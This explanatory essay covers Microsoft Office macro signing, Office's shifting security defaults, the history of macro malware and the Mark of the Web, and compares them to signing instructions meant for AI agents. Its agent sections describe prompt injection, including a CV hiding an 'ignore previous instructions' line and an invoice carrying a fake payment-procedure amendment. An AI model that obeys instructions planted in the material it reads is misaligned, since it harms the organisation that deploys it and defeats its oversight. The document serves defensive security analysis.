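# Signed macros and Mark of the Web in Microsoft Office as precedents for signed documents that instruct AI agents

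## Macros, signatures, file origin and instructions to AI agents

Microsoft Office is a family of programs for creating documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Its files can hold small programs called macros. Since the late 1990s Microsoft has tried several rules for deciding which macros may run on a user's computer. Some depend on a digital signature, which ties a macro to a named publisher. Others depend on the Mark of the Web, metadata that Windows programs attach to a file to record that it came from the internet or another untrusted place. Attackers have found ways around both kinds of rule.

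A similar decision now arises with AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as email, files or payments. An agent that reads a document may act on instructions in it, and an organisation may want to sign the documents that its agents should follow. Office users have been able to sign documents containing macros for more than 25 years. The comparison has limits, mainly because a macro is code and an agent's instructions are ordinary sentences.

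### Documents that are also programs

A macro usually automates office work, such as adding up the columns of an expense form. Most Office macros use Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), a full programming language that can also change settings, open files and control other programs such as the Outlook mail client. A document with a macro is therefore also a program, and opening the document can be enough to run the macro.

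Before 1995, few computer users had reason to worry about opening a letter or a report, because viruses travelled in program files and documents were only data. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*, a news report from September of that year, described Concept, a virus made of Word macros, as the first virus to spread through data files. According to the antivirus company F-Secure, when a user opened an infected document, the virus checked Word's global template, NORMAL.DOT, for signs of an earlier infection. If it found none, it copied its macros there. From then on, every document the user created with the "Save As" command carried the virus to whoever opened it next. One of the macros was named "PayLoad", but it contained only the remark "That's enough to prove my point" and never ran.

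Concept did little damage, but it removed an assumption about which files were safe. It spread on Windows and Macintosh computers because it needed only Word. Virus Bulletin's *In the Beginning was the Word* (1996) classed it as the first of a new breed of virus that depended on an application rather than on a particular operating system. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Microsoft had unwittingly put the virus on a CD-ROM that it sent to hardware manufacturers.

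In March 1999, the Melissa virus showed what a macro could do once many office computers had email. CERT (1999), the computer emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University, published an analysis within days of the first reports. The virus arrived as a Word attachment under the subject "Important Message From", followed by the name of the person whose computer had sent it. If the recipient opened the attachment with macros enabled, the code lowered Word's security settings so that later macros would run without a warning. It then mailed itself to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book it could read, and many large sites reported trouble with their mail servers. Melissa also infected Word's default template, NORMAL.DOT, which in turn infected other documents, so it could leak a victim's own files by mailing them out.

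CERT knew of no new software flaw behind this. Word ran the macro because running macros was a feature, and the macro used Outlook in a way that Outlook allowed, so patching a bug would not have helped much. Microsoft needed a way to distinguish the macros a company wanted from those it did not. Word 2000 already offered one in its "High" security setting, which ignored macros except those from signers the user had chosen to trust.

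### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is a value computed with a secret key, which lets other people check who signed some data and whether the data has changed since. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Signing* describes the procedure for RSA, a widely used signature method:

1. The signer's software runs the document through a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length. CISA's *Understanding Digital Signatures*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency, notes that a change to any part of the document produces a completely different hash.
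2. The software encrypts the hash with the signer's private key, which only the signer should hold. The result is the signature.
3. The signer sends out the document together with the signature.
4. The recipient's software computes its own hash of the document as it arrived.
5. It decrypts the signature with the signer's public key, which anybody may have, and compares the two hashes. If they match, the signature is valid.

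Checking the signature links the document to a key but doesn't establish who owns the key. Anyone can generate a pair of keys and claim to be a bank. A certificate is a statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular person or organisation. A certificate authority checks the applicant's identity, puts the name and public key into the certificate, and signs it with its own private key.

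The recipient then needs a reason to believe the authority. Often a second authority has signed the first one's certificate, and the software follows this chain upwards until it reaches a key that the computer already trusts, called a trust anchor. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid et al., 2018), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST and the National Security Agency, notes that a trust anchor's trustworthiness depends on how it is installed, stored and managed. Companies don't have to buy certificates from a commercial authority. Many corporations issue their own, according to Microsoft's *Obtain a digital certificate and create a digital signature*, and this is the more likely arrangement for documents that never leave the firm.

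Certificates also expire, usually after a year, according to Microsoft's *Digital signatures and certificates*, a help page for Office users. An authority can revoke a certificate earlier, for example after a thief copies the private key, by adding it to a public revocation list. Revocation only works if the recipient's software checks the list.

Without a timestamp, a macro's signature stops verifying when the signing certificate expires, even if nobody has changed the macro. To prevent this, the signer sends the signature to a separate timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs the result. Software that checks the macro years later can then establish that the certificate was valid when the macro was signed, and accept the signature even though the certificate has since expired. Cooper and colleagues add that the same reasoning applies if the signing key is stolen only after the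 signing date.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature lets a recipient conclude that the signed bytes have not changed and that somebody with control of the named signer's private key signed them. It does not quite show that the signer approved them, because a thief who has the key can produce signatures that no recipient can tell from the real ones. CISA warns that a signature's security depends almost entirely on how well the owner protects the private key.

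The term "signed bytes" can also mislead, because a signature may cover less than the whole file. Authenticode, Microsoft's format for signing programs, protects what Microsoft calls code integrity. It detects changes to the executable parts of a file, but other parts can change without breaking the signature.

A signature does not show that the content is safe. Microsoft's 2008 Authenticode specification, quoted by Vuorikoski (2026) in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, says that the signature "does not convey any information about the intent or quality of the software". Microsoft's *Everything you need to know about Authenticode Code Signing* gives the example of an invented publisher, Bad-Guys-R-Us, whose signature would be genuine. An honest publisher can also sign something harmful, and Cooper and colleagues list the possible causes: a mistake, poor controls over who may submit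 code, an insider, or an intruder in the development system. Microsoft (2013) singled out signed installers for special consideration because they download and run other programs.

The argument for signing despite all this rests on accountability. A publisher that signs a program can expect blame if the program does harm, and Microsoft's introduction to code signing describes this as a deterrent. The same document proposed that certificate applicants pledge not to distribute software that they knew, or should have known, to be harmful. Accountability probably restrains established companies, but it does much less to deter a signer who expects to disappear or who is using someone else's key.

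A valid signature can also belong to an outdated document. According to Microsoft's help page, Office treats a document with a valid timestamp as validly signed whatever the age of the certificate. An old version with a known fault therefore verifies just as well as its replacement. To prevent this in software updates, Cooper and colleagues recommend signing the version number along with the code and having the recipient's software reject anything that is not newer than what it already has.

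A signature also doesn't establish that the certificate or signer should be trusted for a particular purpose. The white paper warns of systems that accept certificates "never intended to be used for code signing", or that trust a signer for code that should have come from someone else. A recipient can learn from a signature that the legal department signed a file, but the recipient's own rules have to determine whether that department should issue this sort of file.

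### Who wrote it, how it arrived and what it may do

Who wrote a document, how it arrived and what it may do are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse. A signature gives evidence about who wrote it, and the Mark of the Web about how it arrived. Permissions, such as whether a macro may run or a program may send email, determine what the document can do.

The Concept and Melissa viruses show that a macro can come from a trusted source that did not write it. Microsoft sent Concept to hardware manufacturers on a CD-ROM but had not written the virus. Melissa usually came from the mailbox of someone the recipient knew, who had not written it either and had probably not meant to send anything. Both viruses could do whatever Word allowed a macro to do, which in Melissa's case included changing the security settings that governed the next macro.

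Office has tended to treat evidence of who wrote a macro as permission to run it, as when Word runs a macro because a trusted publisher signed it. This is convenient and often correct, but it fails when an unauthorised person has the publisher's key or when the macro does more than the publisher realised.

### How an AI agent reads a document

An agent consists of a language model and ordinary software around it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent receives a request in plain language, the model turns the request into a plan, and the agent carries out the plan with its tools. If the task involves a document, the software extracts the text and adds it to the model's context window, the text that the model works from, which also contains the developer's standing instructions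 and the user's request. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. Some of the output is an answer for the user, and some is a request to use a tool, which the surrounding software then executes.

No part of a language model's input is reserved for instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, that a language model does not distinguish between data and instructions and that there is only ever a next token. Conventional computers had a related weakness. Eric Lawrence, who works on security at Microsoft, traces it in *AI Injection Attacks*, on the blog text/plain, to the decision to keep code and data in the same memory, which let attackers pass off one as the other. Processor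 and operating-system designers later added memory areas that a program can either write to or execute, but not both. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes this barrier and finds no widely adopted equivalent for language models.

Prompt injection takes advantage of this. An attacker places an instruction in text that the model is supposed to read as material, and the model follows it. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Other attacks are less crude. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters practise on people. A filter that looks for suspicious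 phrases is poorly suited to catching these attacks because their requests seem plausible.

Developers label the parts of the context window to mark the user's words, a tool's output and so on. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested how much these labels affect the role a model assigns to each token, using probes that estimate the role from the model's internal state. In that experiment, the style of the text outweighed the label. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at an average of 83% with no labels, and 85% with labels explicitly marking it as the user's.

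Training models to give more weight to trusted instructions and marking untrusted text more conspicuously both help, though *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (September 2026) counts them as partial reductions of the risk. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists stronger possible designs, including regions of the context that a model could read for information but that could not change its goals or permissions. Even that might not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that hostile data can do harm through the values an agent passes to its tools, without the agent obeying any instruction in the data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent with a fixed plan to email today's calendar to the user's boss. The agent will keep to the plan, but a malicious calendar entry can still rewrite the message.

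Macros and instructions to agents differ most in how easily they can be separated from the rest of a document. Word can keep a macro disabled and still display the letter that contains it, because the macro is a separate object in the file. An agent that has to read an invoice cannot disable one sentence of it unless something has already identified that sentence as an instruction.

### A signed payment procedure

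A signed instruction document is a procedure, policy or other text that an organisation signs and intends an AI agent to follow. Suppose a company's finance department writes a payment procedure. Under the procedure, the agent should pay a supplier's invoice if it matches a purchase order and is below €5,000. It should send larger invoices to the financial controller, and it should never change a supplier's bank details because of an email. The department signs the file with a certificate that the company issued. Before each payment run, the agent's software checks the signature and passes the text to the model, followed by the day's invoices.

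The signature check prevents a stranger from altering the €5,000 limit undetected, or from issuing a new procedure in the department's name without its key. But last year's procedure, with a limit of €20,000, still has a valid signature if it was timestamped, and so does the procedure the department wrote for a subsidiary with different rules. The software needs another way to determine which procedure applies today.

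The invoices are a harder problem because they come from outside and the agent has to read them to do its job. One might contain a paragraph headed "Amendment to payment procedure". Ordinary software can establish that finance did not sign that paragraph, but the model still receives it in the same context window as the real procedure, and any label marking the signed text is just more text that the model processes. David C recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do. He cites a rule of thumb from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it is processing. This rule is easy to apply to an agent that summarises a stranger's email, but harder to apply to the payment agent, which needs both the finance department's authority to pay and the supplier's text to know what to pay in the same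 task.

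## Signed-only macros by default, their abandonment in 2007, and the return of macro malware

On 2 April 1999, shortly after the Melissa outbreak, Microsoft (1999) announced that people who wrote macros for Office 2000 would be able to sign them. By default, Word 2000 would disable any macro that lacked a signature from a trusted source. Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook would still warn users that a document contained macros and let them choose whether to run them.

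Microsoft later extended Word's signed-only default to the rest of Office, then dropped it in 2007. Macro malware had become rare by then, but it returned in 2014, about 15 years after macro signing became available.

### Word 2000 and the High setting

Word's strict default was a security level called High. If a user opened a document with an unsigned macro, Word displayed the document but disabled the macro without notifying the user, according to Microsoft's developer guide *Using Signed Office VBA Projects*. If a macro had a valid signature from someone on the computer's list of trusted sources, later called trusted publishers, Word ran it without asking the user. If the signature did not verify, perhaps because a virus had changed the macro, Word warned the user and disabled the macro. Word also disabled macros signed with an expired or revoked certificate.

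Microsoft's guide doesn't mention a message, but *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?* (Dormann, 2016), a comparison of Office's macro warnings written for CERT, describes one in Office 2000. The message had an OK button, which opened the document with macros disabled, and a Help button. In both accounts, Word gave the user no button to run an unsigned macro.

When a macro had a valid signature from an unfamiliar signer, Word displayed the certificate, and the user could run the macro only by ticking a box labelled "Always trust macros from this author". A user who needed one macro therefore had to trust everything the signer might sign later. Administrators could prevent this by locking the list of trusted sources.

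The High setting also had a large exemption. By default, Office trusted all installed add-ins and templates and did not apply the security level to macros in their folders. According to Microsoft's security notes for Office 2003 developers, users could put macros into some of these folders without administrator rights. The signed-only rule therefore restricted macros in documents that users opened much more than macros already in those folders.

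### Office XP and the Office 2003 settings

Office XP, released in May 2001, made High the default in every application, including Excel. Jeanne Sheldon, a director in the Office engineering team, told Microsoft's press office that the strict default spared users a decision that was "really impossible for the average user to make" (Microsoft, 2002). A user might trust the sender of a file, but the sender might have forwarded it without knowing which macros it contained.

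By the time of Office 2003 there were four security levels. The table gives the behaviour that Microsoft documented for each of them.

| Security level | Signed, signer on the trusted list | Signed, signer not on the list | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Runs silently | Does not run | Does not run |
| High | Runs silently | Office asks whether to trust the source and run the macro | Does not run |
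| Medium | Runs silently | Office asks whether to trust the source and run the macro | Office asks whether to enable the macro |
| Low | Runs silently | Runs silently | Runs silently |

Even at High, the user had to decide whether to trust a signer who was not on the list, so an attacker with any usable certificate could at least get Office to ask. In the table, High and Medium differ only in how Office treated unsigned macros, but most macro viruses were unsigned. Microsoft strongly recommended that all users stay at High or Very High, and that developers choose Medium only in a testing environment.

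### The change in Office 2007

Microsoft dropped the signed-only default in Office 2007. *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system*, a Microsoft guide for administrators, includes a table for converting the old settings into new ones. To get the equivalent of High, an administrator had to turn on a setting that notified users about digitally signed macros only. To get the equivalent of Medium, with the usual trust in installed add-ins, the administrator left the new settings unconfigured. The Office 2007 default was therefore close to Medium, the level that Microsoft had told Office 2003 developers to use only for testing.

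The same guide confirms that earlier versions disabled unsigned macros and gave users no option to enable them, while Office 2007 notified users that a document contained an unsigned macro and let them enable it.

Office 2007 still used signatures to decide which macros to run without asking the user. A macro qualified if it had a valid, current signature from a trusted publisher whose certificate came from a reputable authority. Microsoft also introduced Trusted Locations, folders whose documents Office opens with all macros enabled, signed or not. Neither feature stopped a user from running an unsigned macro in a document stored elsewhere.

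The new notification appeared in a bar above the document. The document opened at once with its macros disabled, and the user could read and edit it without responding to the notification. To run the macros, the user clicked an "Options" button on the bar, read a dialog box that explained the risk, selected "Enable this content" and clicked OK. Dormann thought this was reasonable because Office blocked the macros by default and put the choice to enable them on the same screen as the warning.

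He was much more critical of Office 2010, which replaced these steps with one button on the bar, "Enable Content". The bar did not explain what might happen after a click, and it offered no other obvious choice. To see an explanation, users had to click on the words "Macros have been disabled". Dormann did not discover that those words were clickable until he had almost finished his article. He called the design a step backwards for security, and Office 2013 kept it.

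### Microsoft's reasons

Microsoft began its explanation of the 2007 design with the conflict between security and getting work done. Companies could disable macros and other risky features, but employees then lost tools they used. According to Microsoft, most IT departments had compromised by having Office prompt users about macros from unknown sources. Users could not see the document until they answered, so most of them enabled the macros, as readily for risky files from the internet as for harmless files from colleagues.

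Microsoft concluded from this that Office should not ask users questions they might not be able to answer. It also wanted people to be able to start work as soon as a document opened. The notification bar partly met both aims, since a user who only wanted to read a letter could ignore it. Trusted Locations were supposed to remove the question for files that a company already considered safe.

Sheldon had made nearly the same observation in 2002, that users cannot judge macros, and used it to defend a default that did not leave the decision to them. In 2007 Microsoft moved the question of whether to run a macro to a less disruptive place, but asked it about more macros than the High setting had. The principle that users should not be asked questions they cannot answer arguably favours the older default.

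The two positions are easier to reconcile if Microsoft was comparing the new design with Medium. A company that had already lowered the level to Medium lost no protection in 2007, and its employees could now read a document without first deciding about its macros. The change weakened protection for users who had stayed at High. Microsoft's guide suggests that most businesses had not, but it gives no numbers.

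Later writers often remembered Office 2007 as a tightening of macro security. eWeek's *Visual Basic Rises Again as a Document Malware Scripting Language* and TrustedSec's *Malicious Macros for Script Kiddies* both describe it as the version in which Microsoft disabled macros by default. That is accurate for what happened when a document opened, but it leaves out that Office XP had already disabled unsigned macros, without offering a button to enable them.

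### Documents that told readers to enable macros

The new wave of macro malware needed a person to click. Szappanos (2014), in *VBA is not dead!*, examined 74 malicious Word documents for the security company Sophos, from campaigns that had begun in late January 2014. Their macros were simple, and when a document opened with macros enabled, the code downloaded a program from a fixed web address, saved it and ran it. Unlike Concept and Melissa, these macros did not copy themselves into other documents.

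Since Office would not run the macros by itself, the criminals used the visible part of the document to persuade the reader to enable them. One document showed a blurred transaction report, with instructions for enabling macros to read it and an arrow pointing to where to click. Others were presented as confidential. A few contained text so vague that Szappanos thought the senders were relying on curiosity, and some gave no hint at all.

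Criminals made the security warning part of the deception. According to Paul Ducklin of Sophos, as reported by The Register (2014), they presented the disabled macros as a sign of extra security. They claimed that the document was "protected" and that enabling macros would unscramble it, so readers who noticed the warning could take it as confirmation of the story.

By November 2014 better-known criminal groups were using the method. Virus Bulletin's *Macro malware on the rise again* (2014) named Dridex, a trojan that steals from bank accounts, and TorrentLocker, which encrypts files for ransom. Vigilance Security Magazine described a campaign that used supposed bank-transfer documents presented as coming from a newer version of Office. They displayed the sentence "Macros must be enabled to display the contents of this document", followed by instructions for several versions of Office.

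Since Office 2010, Word, Excel and PowerPoint have been able to open risky files in Protected View, a restricted mode in which macros cannot run. Users therefore often had to click twice to run macros in a downloaded document, first to leave Protected View and then to enable the macros. In an example attack from a March 2016 Microsoft post, an employee leaves Protected View after following instructions in a message at the top of the document.

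Check Point Research's *The Death of "Please Enable Macros" and What it Means* (2022) describes a project that had automatically collected Office documents with such lures since early 2015. It found hundreds of thousands, mostly downloaders for Emotet, another malware family that criminals spread through Office documents. Many went undetected by all the antivirus programs on the scanning service VirusTotal when the researchers first found them.

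A security analyst could recognise the purpose of these documents in half a second. To detect them automatically, Check Point's system read the text in the lure images and looked for requests to enable macros. The criminals responded by distorting the images slightly, so that people could still read them but text-recognition software could not. Check Point then cleaned up the images and accepted near-matches such as "enable adiling", which improved detection considerably.

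### How common the attacks became

Several security companies and agencies recorded the growth, though they counted different things. Proofpoint's *Top Trends of 2015* (2015) dates the shift in email attacks to late October 2014. In the first half of 2015, malicious attachments dominated the campaigns the company saw, and most of them were Word documents with macros. Dridex and other botnets (networks of hijacked computers) sent much of this mail. The Internet Storm Center's *Dridex malspam example from January 2016* reports that Dridex was still by far the most common malicious email with an Office attachment that month.

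Infosecurity Magazine's *Macro-enabled Malware Like Dridex Mounts Fresh Spam Campaigns* reported a Microsoft warning about two other downloaders, Adnel and Tarbir, which mainly affected customers in the United States and Britain. ADMIN Magazine repeated reports that malware from email spam had infected more than 500,000 systems within a short time. It did not say who had counted them, so the figure is only a rough indication of scale.

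In March 2016 Microsoft stated that 98% of the threats aimed at Office used macros, but warned that these were detections and not necessarily successful infections. By a broader measure, Word documents made up 38.5% of malicious files in Microsoft's security report for January to June 2016, according to Petri. In June 2016 CISA's *Increased Risks from Macro-Based Malware* (2016) told organisations to take precautions against the resurgence of macro malware.

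The problem lasted into the next decade. Lagadec (2019), in *Advanced VBA Macros Attack And Defence*, listed more than a dozen malware families and criminal groups that had used macros since 2014, including Dridex, Locky and Trickbot. He said that clicking "Enable Content" was exactly as dangerous as running an unknown program. In February 2022 the software company Netskope reported that malicious Office files made up 31% of the malware downloads it blocked, according to IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022).

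Expel, which monitors other companies' systems for attacks, published the most quoted figure from the end of this period in its *Quarterly Threat Report* (2022). In the first quarter of 2022, 82% of the pre-ransomware incidents it handled began with macro-enabled Word documents or zipped JavaScript files. Pre-ransomware incidents are those in which Expel found malware associated with ransomware groups and removed it before anyone could demand a ransom.

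The 82% combines macro-enabled Office documents (55%) and zipped JavaScript files (27%), though it is sometimes taken as a figure for macros alone. According to Expel's next report, the 55% included both VBA macros in Word and macros in Excel 4.0's older macro language. Pre-ransomware incidents made up only 5% of everything Expel handled that quarter.

These percentages are probably based on a small number of incidents. Expel's figures of 55%, 27%, 18% and 9% for various features of the pre-ransomware cases are all close to multiples of one eleventh, so there may have been as few as eleven incidents, of which nine would make 82%. Among Expel's more numerous cases of ordinary malware, macro-enabled documents started only 10%, while infected USB sticks and other removable media started 48%. Macros were very important to ransomware groups at the time, but Expel's data cannot support a precise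 estimate of how important.

### Users and macro warnings

Microsoft and outside experts agreed that many people enabled macros despite the warnings. Microsoft reported in its guide to Office 2007 that most users dismissed the warnings. In a 2015 report, Microsoft wrote that users had become so accustomed to clicking "Enable content" that they felt confident in judging the risk (quoted in CyberCureME's *Now Microsoft Office 2016 can block macro malware attacks*). Check Point Research estimated that users fell for the lures "by the tens of thousands".

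These are observations by companies and specialists, and none comes from an experiment that showed comparable users different warnings. Dormann's comparison is his own expert judgement of the screens, but it includes Office 97, which warned clearly that macros might harm the computer and offered a button for more information. Melissa still spread among Office 97 users in 1999. A clearer warning in Office 2010 would probably have helped some people, but Melissa's spread suggests a limit to how many.

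One reason is that the warnings did not distinguish harmful macros from useful ones. O'Reilly's *Office 2000 Security* explains that Office could detect macro code in a document but not whether the code was dangerous. An accountant whose monthly spreadsheet contained a macro saw much the same warning for that file as for a Dridex attachment. Enabling the macro was the correct decision for most of the accountant's files, and over several years it would have become a habit.

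### Why businesses did not rely on signing

A signature could have distinguished the accountant's spreadsheet from the attachment if the company had signed its own macros and Office had blocked all others. Dormann recommended this in 2016, using the example of an organisation of 10,000 people in which only ten finance employees needed macros, and only in Excel. For those ten, Excel would run signed macros and silently block unsigned ones. Everyone else would have macros disabled in every Office program.

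The first obstacle was the amount of existing unsigned work. Developers had already built more than 2.3 million professional solutions with Office when Microsoft introduced signing (Microsoft, 1999). Some may not have used macros, but none could have had signed macros, because Office had not supported signing. A company that adopted the signed-only rule had to find its old macros, decide which ones it still trusted, and sign them.

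Some files containing macros were difficult or impossible to sign. According to Microsoft's guide for Office 2000, someone had to open and sign templates and add-ins from earlier versions in the new version before they could run under the strictest security settings. Workbooks with Excel 4.0 macros could not be signed at all, which affected some of the add-ins that came with Excel 2000, including the Solver and the Analysis ToolPak.

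Cost and inconvenience were also factors. According to Microsoft's notes for Office 2003, people who did not want to buy a certificate could make their own with a small program called selfcert.exe and use it to sign their personal macros. This worked well for somebody who wrote macros for one computer, but it was less useful for sharing them. No authority had checked the name in the certificate, so other people's computers had no basis for trusting it. Correcting a macro also invalidated its signature, so the author had to sign it again.

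A department could avoid signing its macros by lowering the security level to Medium or, from 2007, by putting its files in a Trusted Location or telling colleagues to click the notification bar. Under High, the author of an unsigned macro would soon hear from colleagues for whom it did not run. After 2007, those colleagues could run it with one or two extra clicks, which was probably too small a nuisance to justify a certificate and a signing procedure. The size of this effect is unknown because Microsoft's documents do not record how many business macros were signed.

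The option to sign macros therefore did little to stop Dridex or Emotet. Attackers did not need to forge or steal a signature as long as Office would run an unsigned macro after a click. A company that signs procedures for its AI agents could have a similar problem. The finance department's signature on a payment procedure offers little protection if the agent also follows unsigned procedures whenever an employee approves them out of habit.

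Requiring signatures would not have solved everything either. Dormann warned that attackers might obtain trusted signing keys, as some later did.

### Whether the 2007 default caused the return

An article carried by MacSurfer attributed the resurgence of macro malware to "one bad UI decision", replacing the old warning with the notification bar in Office 2007. There is a good case for part of this claim, because the lures of 2014 and later depended on an option to enable unsigned macros, which did not exist at the High security level. A criminal would have had to talk the reader through lowering the level in the security menu, or sign the macro and hope that the reader accepted an unknown publisher.

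The timing fits less well, because Office 2007 had been available for about seven years when Szappanos saw the new campaigns begin. He described macro malware as "practically extinct" for the five years before that, so it was at its rarest after Microsoft had relaxed the default. He credited its near-disappearance mostly to security improvements in Office, although Microsoft had loosened its treatment of unsigned macros in the meantime.

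Many companies kept older versions of Office for years, which may explain part of the delay. The one-click button in Office 2010 is also a more likely cause than the 2007 dialog box, and counting from 2010 shortens the delay to about four years. Even so, neither design produced an immediate wave of attacks.

In June 2007 a subscriber to the security mailing list Full Disclosure, who had seen few macro threats in the previous year, asked whether they were likely to grow. Kletnieks (2007) replied that macros would not become a major threat while attackers had easier ways to get users to run their code. Another subscriber expected macro threats to decline slightly, because an attacker could nearly always find a flaw in a web browser or one of its components.

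Unlike macros, code that exploits such a flaw can run without asking the user for permission, but it works only on computers that have the affected software and lack the relevant update. According to Check Point Research, some criminals were dissatisfied with exploits because victims might already have patched a known flaw, and an unknown one cost more than an ordinary criminal campaign could earn. The company jokingly called the reader's willingness to click "CVE-0", after the numbering system for software flaws, because no update could remove it.

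Better-patched software cannot fully explain the return to macros, however. In March and April 2014, exploits for two Office flaws catalogued in 2010 and 2012 still appeared in more of the malicious documents reported to Szappanos's laboratory than macro downloaders did. Many computers evidently still lacked the updates. In July, The Register cited Szappanos as saying that more than half of recent document attacks used macros, and by 2016 Microsoft put the share for Office threats at 98%. These counts are not directly comparable, but they fit a gradual shift from exploits to macros, a cheaper method, better than a sudden loss of exploits.

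Criminals had also found a new use for macros. Check Point Research argues that VBA was poorly suited to stealing card details or intercepting web traffic, which professional criminals wanted to do after 2000. They instead used the macro only to download a more capable program. Around the same time, users had become more suspicious of program files in their email, so a Word document made a better container. These changes would have made macros attractive to criminals under any Office default that let readers enable them.

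Attackers then had economic reasons to keep reusing macro malware. Writing in Information Security Buzz, Proofpoint listed low costs, easy updates and independence from any particular software flaw among its attractions. Proofpoint sells protection against these attacks and had a reason to stress how effective they were, but its explanation fits the 2014 documents. Most of them probably had a common source, and the author kept revising one Word file instead of starting again. The latest version was revision 91.

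Office XP's strict default probably did not cause the decline of the macro virus, whose end eWeek dates to 2001. Office XP came out in May of that year, and few companies could have installed it quickly enough to produce so sudden a change. Check Point Research instead emphasises that criminals had turned to malware that made money. If most IT departments also chose something like Medium, as Microsoft believed, the signed-only default protected fewer people than its wording suggests.

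The 2007 default probably made the later campaigns much easier but did not start them. It let users enable unsigned macros, which the High setting had prevented, and Office 2010 reduced this to a single click. Criminals took advantage on a large scale once macros had proved useful as downloaders and cheaper than exploits. Comparing infection rates for users of Office 2003 and Office 2010 during the same Dridex campaign would test this explanation better than the order of events can. In 2016 Microsoft gave companies an optional policy to block macros in files from the internet, and in 2022 it made blocking them the default. Both measures depended on Windows having recorded where a file came from.

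## Mark of the Web: how Windows records where a file came from, and how the record is lost

Microsoft introduced the Mark of the Web in 2004, in Windows XP Service Pack 2, to solve a problem with saved web pages. Office and other programs now check the mark to decide how carefully to treat a file. Files lose it easily, and Windows normally treats an unmarked file as if it came from the user's own computer.

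### From saved web pages to all files

Around 2000, Internet Explorer gave a web page on the user's disk more freedom than a page on a website. The most common way to take over a Windows computer then was to plant a web page or script on it, as Eric Lawrence explained in Microsoft's *Understanding Local Machine Zone Lockdown*. Such a page could use ActiveX controls, program components that often ran with unlimited permissions. Even without them, its scripts could read any file on the disk and send the contents to an attacker, because Internet Explorer treated all local files as one site.

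Service Pack 2 blocked scripts and ActiveX controls in local pages unless the user allowed them. This was stricter than the rules for websites, so a harmless page could stop working once someone had saved it. The Mark of the Web fixed this. When Internet Explorer saved a page, it added a comment near the top with the page's original address. Web developers could also write the comment by hand, with a placeholder for the address:

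```
<!-- saved from url=(0014)about:internet -->
```

The number is the length of the address that follows. According to Microsoft's *Mark of the Web*, a 2005 post by the Internet Explorer team, a page with this comment ran with the same permissions as a page on a website. Several readers asked what would stop an attacker from adding the comment to a malicious page. An attacker could add it, but the page would then have only the permissions of any website, which did not include reading local files.

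The mark originally gave a page more permissions than an unmarked page had by default, but marked Office documents get fewer permissions than unmarked ones.

A program or a ZIP file cannot hold an HTML comment, so Microsoft needed another place for the mark. NTFS, the usual Windows file system, lets a file carry extra streams of data alongside its main contents. Windows stores the mark in a stream named Zone.Identifier. Adding or deleting this stream does not change the document itself.

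### The stream and the five zones

The stream is plain text. Microsoft gives this example in its specification:

```
[ZoneTransfer]
ZoneId=3
```

The number refers to one of five security zones, which Windows uses to classify the places that files and web pages come from. *Mark of the Web* (Stevens, 2025) lists them as follows.

| Number | Zone | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Computer | The user's own computer |
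| 1 | Local intranet | Websites on the organisation's internal network |
| 2 | Trusted sites | Websites that the user trusts not to do damage |
| 3 | Internet | All websites that are not in another zone |
| 4 | Restricted sites | Websites that could do damage |

By default, Windows marks only files from zones 3 and 4, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*.

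For years the stream contained only the zone number. Lawrence explains in a 2016 post on text/plain, since updated, that Microsoft left out the file's address to protect users' privacy. The comments in saved web pages had already shown the risk, because attackers could use Google to find pages whose comments included usernames and passwords for file servers. Microsoft later decided to record the address anyway, and since Windows 10 the stream can include the address of the file and of the page that linked to it. *Mark-of-the-Web Bypass*, a guide from the security company Red Canary, shows the stream of a downloaded program with both addresses in full. According to Stevens, the browser leaves out both addresses when the user downloads a file in a private browsing window.

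### How Windows chooses the zone

A browser can write the stream itself, as Firefox does, or have Windows write it, as Chrome does. A program that has Windows write it supplies two addresses, the file's source and the referrer (the page that contained the link). Windows determines the zone of each and uses the less trusted one. If an employee downloads a file from a trusted site by clicking a link on an ordinary website, Windows marks the file as coming from the internet.

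Lawrence describes an exception to this method in the same post. If the program supplies no referrer, for example because the employee typed the address, Windows treats the local computer as the referrer. For this comparison, Windows ranks the local computer below trusted sites, so it assigns the file to zone 0. Windows never writes a mark for zone 0, so the file gets none. The same file can therefore end up with or without a mark, depending on how the employee reached it.

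Some downloads have no ordinary address because a script in the web page created them. A well-designed browser gives these files the placeholder address "about:internet", and Windows treats them as coming from the internet.

The computer's settings also affect whether a file is marked. Other software may have added a website to the trusted list without the user's knowledge, and a network configuration script can make Windows treat internet sites as part of the intranet. Administrators can also turn off marking with a policy.

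### Programs that check the mark

When a user double-clicks a program, the Windows Shell checks for the mark before starting it. If the Shell finds the mark, it checks the program's signature, consults SmartScreen (Microsoft's reputation service) and any installed antivirus software, and asks the user to confirm. None of this happens if someone starts the same program from a command line.

The Shell passes most other downloaded files to the relevant application without a warning, so Word itself has to check the mark on a Word document. Office opens marked documents in Protected View, its restricted mode. Since 2022, Office has also blocked macros in marked files after the user leaves Protected View, with some exceptions.

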